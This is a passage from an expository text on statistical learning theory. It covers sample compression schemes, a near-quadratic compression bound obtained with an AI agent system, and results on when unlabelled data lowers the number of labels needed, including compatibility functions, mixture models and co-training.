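Let r(i) be the rule that the reconstructor returns when it receives corner i alone. Take three consecutive corners that include i, and a sample that gives label 0 to the other two. The sample doesn't contain i, so the compressor can't retain it. The rule it sends must still give i the label 1, because 000 never occurs. Since r(i) must differ from that rule on the three corners, r(i) cannot give label 0 to both of the others. The same reasoning with 0 and 1 exchanged applies to any three corners that include i and are not consecutive, so r(i) cannot give label 1 to both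 of the others. Together these conditions force r(i) to give label 1 to the two neighbours of i and label 0 to the two remaining corners, leaving only the label at i free.

At least three of the five rules r(i) give their own corner the same label. If that label is 1, two of these three corners are neighbours, and their rules agree on both of them and on the corner opposite. If it is 0, two of the three corners are not neighbours, and their rules agree on both of them and on the corner in between. Either way, two different subsets of the same set of three corners lead to the same labelling of that set, which is a contradiction.

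Three retained points are enough for the pentagon, because no rule in the class gives label 1 to more than three corners. So the known gap between VC dimension and unlabelled size is only one point. Pálvölgyi and Tardos looked for a larger gap by combining n separate pentagons into one class of VC dimension 2n. They found that 2n + 1 points suffice for n up to 5, but they conjecture that the number of points needed per pentagon stays strictly above 2 as n grows. Their result does not extend to labelled schemes. According to Cai and colleagues, no known class of VC dimension d needs more than d labelled examples.

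### Does every learnable class have a compression scheme?

Littlestone and Warmuth showed that compression implies learnability and asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension has a compression scheme of bounded size. Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme of size O(d). Warmuth later offered $600 for a proof.

The first general schemes came from boosting, which combines many weak rules into an accurate vote. They retained on the order of d log m examples, so their size still grew with the sample size m. Floyd and Warmuth suggested embedding an arbitrary class in a maximum class of slightly larger VC dimension and using that class's scheme. Bourneuf, Hodor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sample Compression Schemes for Balls in Structurally Sparse Graphs* that Zachary Chase and four colleagues ruled this out in 2024. For some classes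 of VC dimension d, even the smallest extremal class that contains them has a VC dimension exponential in d.

Moran and Yehudayoff answered the original question in 2015 with a scheme of size 2^O(d) for every class. Their construction also uses a vote:

1. Put any weights on the sample points. Because the class is learnable, O(d) of the examples are enough to produce a rule that is correct on at least two thirds of the weight.
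2. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then one probability distribution over such rules that works for all the points at once. At every sample point, a rule drawn from this distribution is correct with probability at least 2/3.
3. A limited number of draws from the distribution gives a list of rules whose majority is correct at every sample point. The compressor retains the examples that produce these rules, with side information that records which examples belong to which rule.

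The size of the scheme depends on the length of the list. A union bound over the m sample points would require about log m rules, which is why the size of older schemes depended on m. Moran and Yehudayoff avoided this by exchanging the roles of points and rules. The dual VC dimension d* is the largest number of rules on which the points produce every possible pattern of labels. A list of O(d*) rules keeps the share of correct votes within 1/8 of its expected value at every point, however many points there are. Since 2/3 − 1/8 is more than half, the majority vote is still correct. The scheme's size is on the order of k log k, where k = d × d*.

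The dual dimension is always below 2^(d+1), which gives the exponential bound. For many geometric classes it is much smaller. For example, half-spaces in r dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin have a dual dimension of at most r, so the scheme's size is only about r² log r. But some classes have an exponential dual dimension, and for these the bound went unimproved for more than ten years.

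### The near-quadratic scheme of 2026

In November 2026, Cai and colleagues proved that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme that keeps O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) bits of side information. The proof came from Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents, running on Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon. The researchers asked it to resolve the conjecture, or failing that to find a polynomial or subexponential bound, and gave it no hints. Its first scheme had size about d^16, and it then lowered the exponent to 6, 3 and finally 2, at a total cost of about $344. The researchers afterwards simplified the proof and worked out how it relates to earlier results.

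The scheme again reconstructs a weighted vote, but it describes the voters much more compactly. For a finite class, the compressor and reconstructor share an arbitrary order of all the rules, fixed in advance. (A compactness argument extends the result to infinite classes.) The compressor then sends a set W of sample points without labels. For each labelling of W that the class can produce, the reconstructor takes as a candidate the first rule in the order that produces that labelling. By the Sauer–Shelah bound, there are at most (|W| + 1)^d candidates. The reconstructor does not need the correct labels of W, because it has a candidate for every labelling the class can produce.

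**Setting the weights.** Suppose for now that there is a good weighting of the candidates, one that puts at most a quarter of its weight on wrong candidates at each sample point. The compressor cannot send this weighting directly, since it may involve a huge number of candidates. Instead it runs the multiplicative weights algorithm, starting with equal weights. In each round the compressor finds the sample point where the current weights do worst, records it with its label, and reduces the weight of every candidate that is wrong there. By a standard theorem, the average error of this procedure over many rounds exceeds that of the good weighting by very little. After O(d log d) rounds, the average of all the weightings puts less than half its weight on wrong candidates at every sample point, so its majority vote fits the whole sample. The reconstructor can repeat the calculation exactly from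 the O(d log d) recorded examples.

**Choosing the points without labels.** The harder task is to find a small W whose candidates have a good weighting. W divides the class into cells, and two rules share a cell if they agree on every point in W. The candidate of a cell is its first rule in the order. The compressor also keeps a probability distribution over the whole class. At the start, W is empty, so one cell contains every rule, and all the probability is on one rule that makes no mistakes on the sample. That rule may not be a candidate, because it may come late in the order.

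In each round the compressor shifts probability within the cells towards earlier rules, raising the probability of a mistake at each sample point by at most a small amount δ. The shift is determined by a game in which two players each choose a permitted distribution. A cell is drawn at random, each player draws a rule from that cell using their distribution, and the earlier rule wins. The compressor uses an equilibrium distribution, which no permitted alternative beats more than half the time.

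If the candidates now hold at least a quarter of the probability, the search is over. Otherwise only the limits on mistakes at certain sample points can be preventing a further shift. Linear programming duality converts those limits into a probability distribution over sample points. Points drawn from it tend to separate rules that are far apart in the order but still share a cell. There are then two cases:

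- In cells that together hold at least half of the probability, a single rule has more than half of its cell's share. One last batch of O(d² log² d) points separates these dominant rules from all earlier ones. They become candidates, and together they hold more than a quarter of the probability.
- Otherwise, the probability is spread out within the cells. A batch of about 2/δ points splits enough of it to raise the entropy of the cells by more than 1/128 of a bit.

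Entropy measures how evenly the probability is distributed over the cells. It starts at zero and cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of cells, which is at most d log₂(|W| + 1). Each round of the second kind adds a fixed amount of entropy, but this upper limit grows only logarithmically with |W|, so the rounds must stop after O(d log d) of them. With δ of order 1/(d log d), each round adds O(d log d) points, for a total of O(d² log² d).

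The value of δ also keeps the probability of a mistake at any sample point below 1/16 throughout. The candidates hold at least a quarter of the distribution, so restricting it to them multiplies this probability by at most four. The probability therefore stays below 1/4, as the weighting step requires.

The theorem concerns growth in d, and the constants in its proof are enormous. For d = 1, the proof allows W to contain more than two billion points, whereas thresholds need only one. The theorem also does not lower the number of labels a learner needs, since the compression bound gives roughly d²/ε labels for the new scheme and Hanneke's algorithm already achieves d/ε. The theorem is important because it narrows the gap between compression and learnability from exponential to at most a factor of about d.

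### What is still open

The linear conjecture remained open at the end of November 2026. Cai and colleagues leave it as the next goal and observe that most of their scheme's size comes from the points without labels. Chernikov's later paper, *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026), also lists the O(d) bound as unsolved.

Chernikov proved that every class of VC dimension d has a proper scheme of size 2^O(d), meaning one whose output rule always belongs to H. Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme and the near-quadratic one are not proper, because they output a majority vote of rules from H, which need not belong to H. Earlier proper schemes covered special families. For example, Bourneuf and colleagues built one of size O(t log t) for balls in graphs of treewidth t, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree.

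In that construction, the majority vote is only an intermediate step. The retained points determine a list of candidate rules from H and a list of test points. If no candidate fits the sample, a bounded number of test points restricts H to a class whose VC dimension on the sample is lower by at least one. This can happen at most d times before a candidate fits. The side information specifies which candidate the reconstructor should return. Neither of the November results establishes whether a proper scheme of polynomial size always exists.

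The equivalence between learning and bounded compression also depends on there being two labels, in which case a fixed VC dimension guarantees a compression scheme of fixed size. Pabbaraju (2026), in *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour*, constructed classes with c labels for which every scheme has size at least of order √(log c). The Natarajan dimension, a standard counterpart of the VC dimension for more than two labels, is 1 for these classes, its lowest non-trivial value.

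### Retained points are different from extra unlabelled data

A compression scheme for thresholds can keep a single point without its label, and the near-quadratic scheme keeps nearly all its points without labels. This does not imply that a learner with many unlabelled points could learn from fewer labels. Extra unlabelled points are drawn without regard to the labels, whereas a compressor chooses its points after reading every label in the sample, so its choice carries information about the labels.

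The points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 show the difference. If their labels are 11000, the compressor keeps 2, and if they are 11110, it keeps 4. A reconstructor that receives 4 can work out that every sample point up to 4 has label 1 and every higher one has label 0. A semi-supervised learner that receives all five points without labels also has 4, but it would have 4 whatever the target was, because nobody used the labels to select it.

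The choice of points can carry a lot of information. Specifying four patients out of 1,000 takes about 35 bits, and in the rectangle scheme all of these bits describe where the ill patients are. In the near-quadratic scheme, the compressor selects W by checking how often rules are wrong at each sample point, which requires the correct labels of the entire sample.

The number of retained points also differs from the label complexity, which is the number of labels needed for learning. The rectangle scheme keeps four patients, but the hospital had to test all 1,000 to find out which four to keep. The proof of the error bound also uses the labels of the other 996, because a bad rectangle would probably have disagreed with at least one of them.

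One part of the near-quadratic scheme carries over to semi-supervised learning. The candidate list depends on W but not on any labels, so a learner can build one from n random unlabelled points before it sees a label. If n is large enough, any two rules at disagreement distance above ε will probably differ on at least one of these points. The candidate that agrees with the target on all n points then has error at most ε, and the list is an ε-cover.

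The learner still needs labels to find a good candidate. A union bound over up to (n + 1)^d candidates shows that on the order of (d ln n)/ε labels suffice, which is no improvement on what a supervised learner needs. A list built this way can save labels only if the marginal distribution makes the list much shorter.

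## The case that unlabelled data saves few labels without assumptions about the labels

A learner with enough unlabelled points can build an ε-cover before it sees a label, but it may then need about as many labels to choose a rule from the cover as a supervised learner needs altogether. Ben-David and colleagues argued in 2008 that this is normal, and that unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor unless the learner makes strong assumptions about how labels relate to the distribution of inputs. They expected this to hold for every hypothesis class and every marginal, including those with obvious clusters.

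Knowledge about the labels alone does not make unlabelled data much more useful, because a supervised learner can often use that knowledge too. If doctors know that a disease only occurs below some protein level, they can consider only threshold rules on that level, with or without data from unlabelled patients. Unlabelled data might still help when the learner knows how the labels relate to the structure of that data, but Ben-David and colleagues give examples with Gaussian clusters in which even this kind of knowledge misleads common methods.

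They tell their semi-supervised learner the exact marginal distribution, so their lower bounds also hold for learners with any finite number of unlabelled points.

### A marginal that is hard even when known

The standard lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε applies even to learners that know the distribution. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) derives the d/ε term from a single distribution on a shattered set.

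Suppose a class shatters 101 points, and let ε = 0.01. Give one point probability 0.92 and each of the other 100 points probability 0.0008. The learner may know these probabilities, since only the target is hidden. Of 312 labelled examples, about 25 will fall on the 100 light points, so at least half of the light points will almost certainly remain unlabelled. Because the class allows every labelling, any prediction for an unlabelled point is wrong for half of the targets that fit the labelled examples. Averaged over these targets, the learner mislabels at least 25 light points, which have a total probability of 0.02, or 2ε.

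The error on the light points is at most their total probability, 8ε, so it can average 2ε only if it exceeds ε more than a seventh of the time. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues use this to show that for d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) labels.

Two rules are enough to establish the log(1/δ)/ε term. Suppose they disagree with probability slightly above 2ε, and a coin flip decides which one is the target. With probability about (1 − 2ε)^m, none of the m labelled examples falls where the rules disagree. The learner then has no evidence about which rule is the target, and no single rule is within ε of both, so it fails at least half the time. Darnstädt and colleagues use this argument for arbitrary marginals. Knowing the marginal never removes the term if the class contains two rules that disagree with about that probability.

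The d/ε term comes from one specially constructed marginal, so it does not rule out large savings on others. Ben-David and colleagues therefore compare the two kinds of learner on each marginal separately.

### The rescaling trick

For thresholds, a learner that knows D can replace each input x with its percentile F(x), the probability of an input at or below x. If D is smooth, meaning that it has a density, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of D. A threshold with cutoff t becomes a threshold with cutoff F(t), and the disagreement distance between any two thresholds stays the same. The learner can therefore run a method designed for the uniform distribution and translate the resulting cutoff back to the original scale.

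Conversely, a method for a smooth D gives a method for the uniform distribution that needs the same number of labels. So when the marginal is known, learning thresholds takes exactly as many labels under one smooth marginal as under any other. Thresholds are no easier to learn when the inputs form two clusters with an almost empty gap between them than when they are evenly spread, because the gap takes up almost none of the percentile scale.

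The trick applies to any class that keeps its form when the line is stretched or squeezed, such as unions of at most d intervals. It is also useful for lower bounds, since a result for the uniform distribution covers every smooth marginal.

### How many labels thresholds need

The supervised rule that puts its cutoff at the highest input with label 1 needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 300 labels.

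A learner that knows the distribution can do better. On the percentile scale, let ℓ be the highest sample point with label 1 and r the lowest with label 0. The true cutoff t lies somewhere between them, and the learner chooses the midpoint. Its error is

|t − (ℓ + r)/2| = |(t − ℓ) − (r − t)| / 2,

which is half the difference between the two distances from t to its neighbours. For the error to reach ε, one of these distances must be at least 2ε, so a stretch of length 2ε on one side of t must contain no sample point. The probability of this is at most (1 − 2ε)^m for each side. The learner therefore fails with probability at most 2(1 − 2ε)^m, and

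m ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε) + ln 2/(2ε)

labels are enough. (If all the labels are the same, the learner uses the end of the scale in place of the missing neighbour.) For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 185 labels. Ben-David and colleagues obtain the same bound by integrating over the possible positions of ℓ and r.

The midpoint rule needs fewer labels because it can fail only if there is an empty interval of length 2ε, whereas an empty interval of length ε is enough for the simple rule to fail. The factor 2 in front of (1 − 2ε)^m accounts for both sides and adds only the smaller term ln 2/(2ε) to the bound on the number of labels.

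Suppose the highest input with label 1 is at 4 and the lowest with label 0 is at 9. If 40% of all inputs lie below 4 and 44% lie below 9, the learner places its cutoff at the 42nd percentile, so its error is at most 2%. On the original scale, this cutoff might be 4.1 or 8.9. A supervised learner cannot find it, because it has no sample points between 4 and 9 to show how the 4% of inputs in that range are distributed.

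No other use of the distribution can save many more labels. Suppose that t is equally likely to be anywhere on the percentile scale. The sample points divide the scale into m + 1 gaps, and the learner can tell from the labels only which gap contains t. Any cutoff the learner picks is within ε of t only if t lies in a stretch of length at most 2ε, so in a gap of length g the cutoff fails on a stretch of length at least g − 2ε. Summing over the gaps and averaging over samples gives a failure probability of at least (1 − 2ε)^(m+1). At ε = 0.01, this bound stays above 0.05 up to m = 147. The number of labels needed with a known distribution is therefore between 148 and 185. As δ becomes small, the upper and lower bounds both approach ln(1/δ)/(2ε), half the number of labels that the simple supervised rule needs.

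Matti Kääriäinen proposed a general version of the midpoint method in 2005. It chooses, from all the rules that fit the labels, the one whose greatest disagreement distance from the others is smallest. If two of these rules are at distance w, the triangle inequality implies that no rule is closer than w/2 to both. Choosing the central rule instead of an arbitrary rule that fits the labels can therefore at best halve the largest possible error for a given sample.

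This does not prove that the saving in labels is at most a factor of two for every class. The largest possible error is the error on the worst target for a given sample, but in the PAC model the target is fixed before the sample is drawn. A learner whose largest possible error is high on most samples can still do well if, for any given target, only a few samples lead to such a high error.

### Is the gain for thresholds real?

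The figure of 300 labels is for one supervised rule, and a better rule might need fewer. But Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that no supervised method can improve on ln(1/δ)/ε asymptotically. They noted that choosing randomly between ℓ and r does not achieve the known-distribution rate.

Helmbold and Long (2012) studied the same class, which they called "initial intervals", in *New Bounds for Learning Intervals with Implications for Semi-Supervised Learning*. They measured the average probability of a mistake on the next input after m labelled examples. Earlier work had placed the best possible supervised guarantee between about 1/(2m) and 1/m, and this gap had remained for nearly two decades.

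Helmbold and Long proved that about 1/(2m) is achievable when the distribution is known, again using the midpoint method. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere, it falls in a particular gap of length g with probability g, and the midpoint is then g/4 away on average, so this gap contributes g²/4 to the error. To handle a fixed target, they join the ends of the percentile scale into a circle and average over rotations of the sample. The squared gaps between m random points on a circle add up to 2/(m + 1) on average, so the total error is at most 1/(2m + 2), or just under 0.5% for 100 labels.

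They also extended the rescaling trick to marginals in which single inputs have positive probability. Such an input occupies an interval of the percentile scale, and the learner gives each occurrence a random position within that interval. The percentiles are then uniform again, so the bound of 1/(2m + 2) holds for these marginals too.

Without knowledge of the distribution, every learner has an average error of at least about 1/(√e × m), or 0.607/m, for some combination of target and marginal. The proof puts a small spike of probability, 1/(2m), right next to the true cutoff and spreads the rest evenly. Whether the spike has label 1 or 0 depends on a coin flip. There are two main cases:

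- With probability about 0.61, no labelled example falls on the spike. The learner does not know where the spike is and mislabels it half the time, which adds 1/(4m) to the usual average error of 1/(2m).
- With probability about 0.30, exactly one labelled example falls on the spike. A single example there looks like any other, so the average error is still at least about 1/(2m).

Together these cases give 0.61 × 0.75/m + 0.30 × 0.5/m, or about 0.607/m. In the worst case, a learner that does not know the distribution therefore makes at least 21% more mistakes than one that does. It makes at most twice as many, because the older supervised guarantee of about 1/m still holds.

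A spike also separates the two learners in the PAC model. Give the spike probability ε and again let a coin flip decide its label. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the m labelled examples falls on the spike, and the supervised learner then mislabels it half the time. It therefore needs about ln(1/(2δ))/ε labels, or 230 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If the spike is a very short interval rather than a single point, the marginal is smooth and the midpoint method needs only 185 labels, because a learner that knows where the spike is can place its cutoff inside it and get half of it right. As δ shrinks, the ratio of the two label counts approaches 2, which agrees with the conjecture about supervised learners. The spike must be chosen separately for each ε, so the argument does not show a factor of two on any fixed marginal.

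Maximum-margin methods place the cutoff halfway between ℓ and r on the original scale, which can give a larger error than using the percentiles. Helmbold and Long consider a long list of equally likely inputs, 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, with the true cutoff in the middle of the list. Every input is at most a third of the next larger one, so the halfway point between ℓ and r lies above all the inputs between them. The learner labels all of these inputs 1, although some should be 0. Its average error can come arbitrarily close to 1/m, twice what it would be if the learner knew the distribution.

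These gains occur when inputs are concentrated at the boundary between the labels, whereas researchers who argue for semi-supervised learning usually assume that inputs are sparse there.

### Noisy labels and unions of intervals

In the agnostic setting, Ben-David and colleagues show that knowing the marginal does not change the order of the label complexity for thresholds. Suppose every input has the same probability of having label 1, either 0.51 or 0.49, and the learner must find out which. The best rule labels everything 1 in the first case and everything 0 in the second. Both rules are thresholds with the cutoff at one end of the range.

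The inputs are irrelevant here, so the problem is the same as detecting the bias of a coin. Knowing exactly how the inputs are distributed cannot help. The proof requires at least

(1/(4ε²) − 1) × ln(1/(8δ))

labels, which is about 2,290 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Since ERM succeeds with on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² labels under any marginal, the supervised and known-distribution requirements differ by at most a constant factor.

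Unions of at most d intervals have VC dimension 2d. To show that they are hard under every smooth marginal, Ben-David and colleagues divide the percentile scale into 2d blocks of equal probability. A union of d intervals can give the blocks any pattern of labels, because 2d blocks contain at most d separate runs of 1s. The blocks therefore behave like a shattered set of 2d points. If the labels in each block are flips of a slightly biased coin, the learner has to estimate the direction of 2d separate biases. Including the confidence term, it needs on the order of

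(2d + ln(1/δ))/ε²

labels, and supervised ERM achieves this order too.

This result is stronger than the earlier worst-case argument because it holds for every smooth marginal on the line rather than a specially constructed one. Each of these marginals can be divided into 2d such blocks, so even a learner that knows the distribution cannot avoid the dependence on the VC dimension.

### The two conjectures

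Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that these results extend to all classes. Let m(A, P, ε, δ) be the number of labels that learner A needs on the learning problem P, and let D_h again be the problem with marginal D and target h. Their Conjecture 4, for the realisable setting, has the following form:

1. For every hypothesis class H,
2. there are a constant c ≥ 1 and a supervised learner A such that
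3. for every marginal D and every learner B that knows D,
4. sup m(A, D_h, ε, δ) ≤ c × sup m(B, D_h, ε, δ), where each supremum is over all h in H,
5. whenever ε and δ are small enough, for instance below 1/c.

Conjecture 5 is the agnostic version. It has the same order of quantifiers, but each supremum is over all joint distributions of inputs and labels whose marginal over inputs is D, and the learners must come within ε of the error of the best rule in H.

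The constant c may depend on the class, but it must be the same for all marginals and all small ε and δ. The supervised learner A must also be chosen before the marginal D, while B can be different for each D. If A could be chosen after D, the conjecture would be trivial, because someone could build knowledge of D into A and still call it supervised.

The comparison also judges the supervised and semi-supervised learners each on its own worst-case target. Comparing them target by target would be meaningless, as Ben-David and colleagues show with a supervised learner that has a default threshold. It returns the default if that fits all the labels, and otherwise returns the leftmost threshold with the fewest mistakes. This is a valid PAC learner for thresholds, but it needs no labels when the default is the target. So for any semi-supervised learner, some supervised learner does better on some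 target.

In 2008, Ben-David and colleagues proved Conjecture 4 for thresholds on the real line and Conjecture 5 for thresholds and unions of d intervals, both only for smooth marginals. They believed the results would generalise beyond these simple classes, but the rescaling trick depends on the ordering of the line and has no obvious counterpart for classes such as rules over lists of yes-or-no symptoms.

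Darnstädt and colleagues later found that Conjecture 4 is too strong because it requires the same error ε of both learners. Even for simple classes, such a general comparison is possible only if the supervised learner may have a larger error, so they allow it 2ε. They also constructed a class of infinite VC dimension for which no constant factor is enough.

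## The case that unlabelled data helps when labels follow the structure of the data

The conjectures of Ben-David and colleagues concern learners that must handle every target in the class on every marginal distribution. People who label scans or web pages, however, usually expect some structure, such as inputs in the same cluster sharing a label or the boundary between two labels running where inputs are sparse. Balcan and Blum (2010), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, point out that the basic PAC model cannot express these expectations. They add a score for how well a rule suits the inputs, and prove that unlabelled points can then replace a large share of the labels.

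According to Mey and Loog, most assumptions of this kind are versions of one idea, that inputs close to each other tend to share a label. Under the cluster assumption, two inputs are close if they belong to the same cluster, while under the manifold assumption they are close if a short path joins them along the curved surface on which the data lie. Mey and Loog cite a 2007 result by John Lafferty and Larry Wasserman that knowing this surface does not improve the learning rate unless the labels also vary smoothly along it, because a supervised learner can adapt to the surface by itself.

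One reason to expect labels to follow the structure of the data is that labels sometimes cause the inputs, as an illness causes symptoms. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that in such cases the distribution of the inputs carries information about how to predict the label. They expected no such information when the inputs cause the label, as risk factors cause an illness.

### Compatibility between a rule and the inputs

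Balcan and Blum's compatibility function χ(h, x) assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every rule h and input x. The compatibility of h with the marginal distribution is its average,

χ(h, D) = E[χ(h, x)], where x ~ D,

and 1 − χ(h, D) is the rule's unlabelled error, a measure of how implausible the rule is before any labels arrive. To require a margin, the learner can set χ(h, x) to 1 if x lies further than some distance γ from the boundary of h, and to 0 otherwise. The unlabelled error is then the probability of an input within γ of the boundary.

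Because compatibility is an average over single inputs, a learner can estimate it from a finite unlabelled sample. Some natural scores can't be estimated this way, such as the width of the widest band around the boundary with probability exactly zero, because no finite sample can distinguish zero from a very small probability. The number of unlabelled points needed to estimate compatibility for all rules at once depends on the VC dimension of the functions χ(h, ·), which may be larger than that of the class of rules. A sufficiently complicated score can therefore require a huge unlabelled sample even when the rules are thresholds.

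The simplest theorem concerns a finite class H that contains the target, where the target's unlabelled error is zero. Let H_D(ε) be the set of rules in H with unlabelled error at most ε. It is enough to have

n = (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε unlabelled points and

m = (ln|H_D(ε)| + ln(2/δ)) / ε labels.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that is compatible with all the unlabelled points and fits all the labels then has error at most ε. The proof uses the finite-class argument twice, each time with failure probability δ/2. The unlabelled points first eliminate every rule with unlabelled error above ε, so only rules in H_D(ε) remain. The labels then eliminate every remaining rule with error above ε.

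The size of the whole class now affects only the number of unlabelled points. If the target has unlabelled error t > 0, a similar theorem holds with H_D(t + 2ε) in place of H_D(ε), and the number of unlabelled points grows as 1/ε².

A hospital that records 100 yes-or-no symptoms can illustrate one of Balcan and Blum's examples. Each rule lists some of the symptoms and labels a patient as having a disease if the patient has any of them, so there are 2^100 rules. Suppose the doctors believe that every symptom indicates either the disease or something harmless, and that no patient has symptoms of both kinds. A rule is then compatible with a patient if its list includes all or none of the patient's symptoms.

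The learner draws a graph with one node for each symptom and connects two symptoms if some unlabelled patient has both. A compatible list contains either all the symptoms in a connected component or none of them. If there are two components, only four lists are compatible. For ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem then requires 1,461 unlabelled patients and 102 labels, whereas the finite-class bound without compatibility requires 1,447 labels. But if every patient has exactly one symptom, the graph has no connections, so all 2^100 lists remain compatible and the unlabelled patients don't reduce the number of labels required.

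If the doctors are unsure of their belief, they can merge two rankings of the rules, one by compatibility and one they fixed in advance, by taking rules from each in turn. Each rule's position in the merged ranking is at most twice its position in whichever ranking places it higher. By Balcan and Blum's bound, the merged ranking needs at most ln 2/ε more labels than the better of the two, or 14 in the example.

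### When the remaining rules are far apart

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients with 100 numerical measurements each, and considers every linear boundary. Such boundaries can divide 1,000 points in general position in about 10^140 ways. With equal weights and 100 labels, the pool argument gives no guarantee.

Now suppose the patients form two tight groups of 500, and the doctors require a margin wide enough to exclude any boundary through either group. Only four labellings are left: all 1, all 0, and the two that give the groups different labels. The pool argument then gives a bound of 41 errors. A bound based on VC dimension would not reflect this improvement. Balcan and Blum note that the compatible linear boundaries can have as large a VC dimension as the full class, even though they are nearly all alike under this marginal.

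Even the limit of 41 is very cautious. Each of the three wrong labellings mislabels at least one whole group, so one label from each group is enough to identify the correct labelling exactly. Six random labels cover both groups with probability about 97%. They are enough only if the margin assumption is true. If it might be false, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε further labels to check the result. For example, confirming at 95% confidence that a given rule has an error below 1% takes about 300 labels.

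A learner can still go wrong by accepting any rule that is compatible and fits the labels. Balcan and Blum show this with a network of two groups, each with all its members linked to each other. As a numerical example, suppose each group has 500 members and 12,500 links run between the groups, spread evenly. The target labels one group 1 and the other 0, so it cuts those 12,500 links. Suppose the learner has 40 labels, 20 from each group. A rule that gives label 1 only to the 20 points already labelled 1, and 0 to everything else, fits all the labels and cuts only 10,100 links. It looks more compatible than the target but is wrong on 480 of the 1,000 points.

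Using an ε-cover avoids this mistake. Every labelling that cuts few enough links is close to one of the two constant labellings, to the target, or to the target's opposite. The learner picks one representative of each of these four kinds, then uses the labels to choose among them. The bad rule differs from the all-0 labelling on 20 points, so all-0 represents it. The 20 labels of 1 rule out all-0.

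### Mixtures: finding the groups and naming them

Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover studied an especially favourable case in 1995 and 1996. They assumed that the inputs with each label come from their own distribution, so the marginal is a mixture of two components. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions. In the 1995 paper, the learner knows both components and their proportions, but not which component has which label. It could learn the components and proportions from unlimited unlabelled data if the mixture determines its components uniquely. In the 1996 paper, the learner also has to estimate the proportions from unlabelled points.

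For example, suppose ill and healthy patients are equally common, and their protein levels follow two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 4 and 6. The best boundary is at 5, which still gives an error of 15.9% because the curves overlap. A learner can find both curves, and hence the boundary, from unlabelled patients, but cannot tell which side is ill. That leaves two candidate rules, and the wrong one has an error of 84.1%.

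Each labelled patient supports the right candidate with probability 84.1%. The majority supports the wrong one 3.1% of the time with five labels, and only 0.4% with eleven. The average error in excess of 15.9% therefore drops from about 2.1% to 0.24%, and it keeps falling exponentially with more labels. Castelli and Cover's test does better than a majority vote because it gives more weight to patients whose protein level clearly belongs to one curve. A supervised learner given the shape of the curves still has to estimate their centres from labelled patients, and its excess error falls only in proportion to 1/m.

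Dan and colleagues extend this approach to K classes and to learners that find the components only approximately. The learner can label each region by majority vote, as long as the right class is clearly more common there than any other. When the classes are equally common, this takes on the order of K log K labels, as in the coupon collector's problem. With ten equally common classes that do not overlap, it takes 29 random labels on average to see every class.

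Balcan and Blum consider the mixture assumption too strong for most applications. A collection of documents may divide sensibly by topic, language or author, but the assumption allows only one division, and labels are needed only to name its parts.

### Co-training: two views of the same input

Blum and Mitchell (1998) proposed a less restrictive assumption in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. They assumed that each input has two parts, or views, and that either view alone is enough to determine the label. A web page, for instance, has the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. A pair of rules, one for each view, is compatible with the marginal if the two always agree on inputs drawn from it.

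Agreement between the views is enough to ensure that two examples sharing a view have the same label, as do any examples connected by a chain of shared views. A learner that memorises can therefore label a whole connected component from one labelled example. With k components, it needs at most on the order of k/ε labels, however many pages there are.

For larger problems, Blum and Mitchell assume that the two views are independent given the label. For example, once we know that a page is a course home page, the words on it give no further information about the words in its links. Under this assumption, a learner can use a weak clue in one view to train a rule for the other.

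Suppose that 22% of pages are course pages, that 10% of all pages contain the word "handouts", and that 60% of the pages containing it are course pages. The learner labels a page 1 if it contains "handouts" and 0 otherwise. This mislabels 73% of course pages and 5% of other pages. But by independence, the mistakes are unrelated to the link words among pages with the same true label, so they act as random noise.

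Suppose "homework" appears in the links to half of the course pages and 5% of the others. It will then appear in links to 32% of pages with "handouts" but only 13% of pages without. The learner can detect this difference without any true labels. Blum and Mitchell prove in general that such an initial clue and unlabelled data are enough to reach any desired accuracy, provided the class for the second view can be learned from randomly corrupted labels. The proof requires only that the clue's two error rates add up to less than 1, and in this example they add up to 0.78.

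Balcan and Blum later reduced the requirement to one labelled example. Suppose a rule applies to both views and gives label 1 to a fraction a of the views in one class. Two independent views from this class then get different labels with probability 2a(1 − a), which is 18% for a = 10%. A rule whose predictions for the two views almost always agree must therefore give the same label to nearly all views within each class, so it is close to the target, the opposite of the target, or one of the two constant rules. The learner can recognise the constant rules without labels. If it has a rule within τ of either the target or its opposite, it can use one random labelled example to choose between that rule and its negation, and it chooses wrongly with probability at most τ.

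For linear rules, this leads to an efficient algorithm. It runs co-training from many random boundaries and keeps the result whose predictions agree best, excluding any that give almost every point the same label. Without independence, finding a linear rule that fits the labels and agrees on all pairs is NP-hard.

Independence of the two views given the label is a strong assumption, and Blum and Mitchell remark that the strength of their own theorem suggests it is not very plausible for web pages. A 2004 paper by Balcan and others introduced a weaker condition called expansion. Roughly, whenever the learner is confident about some examples in each view, there must be enough examples where it is confident in only one view, so that this view can supply labels for the other. Balcan and Blum note that a small number of labels is still enough under expansion, but their efficient algorithm requires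 independence.

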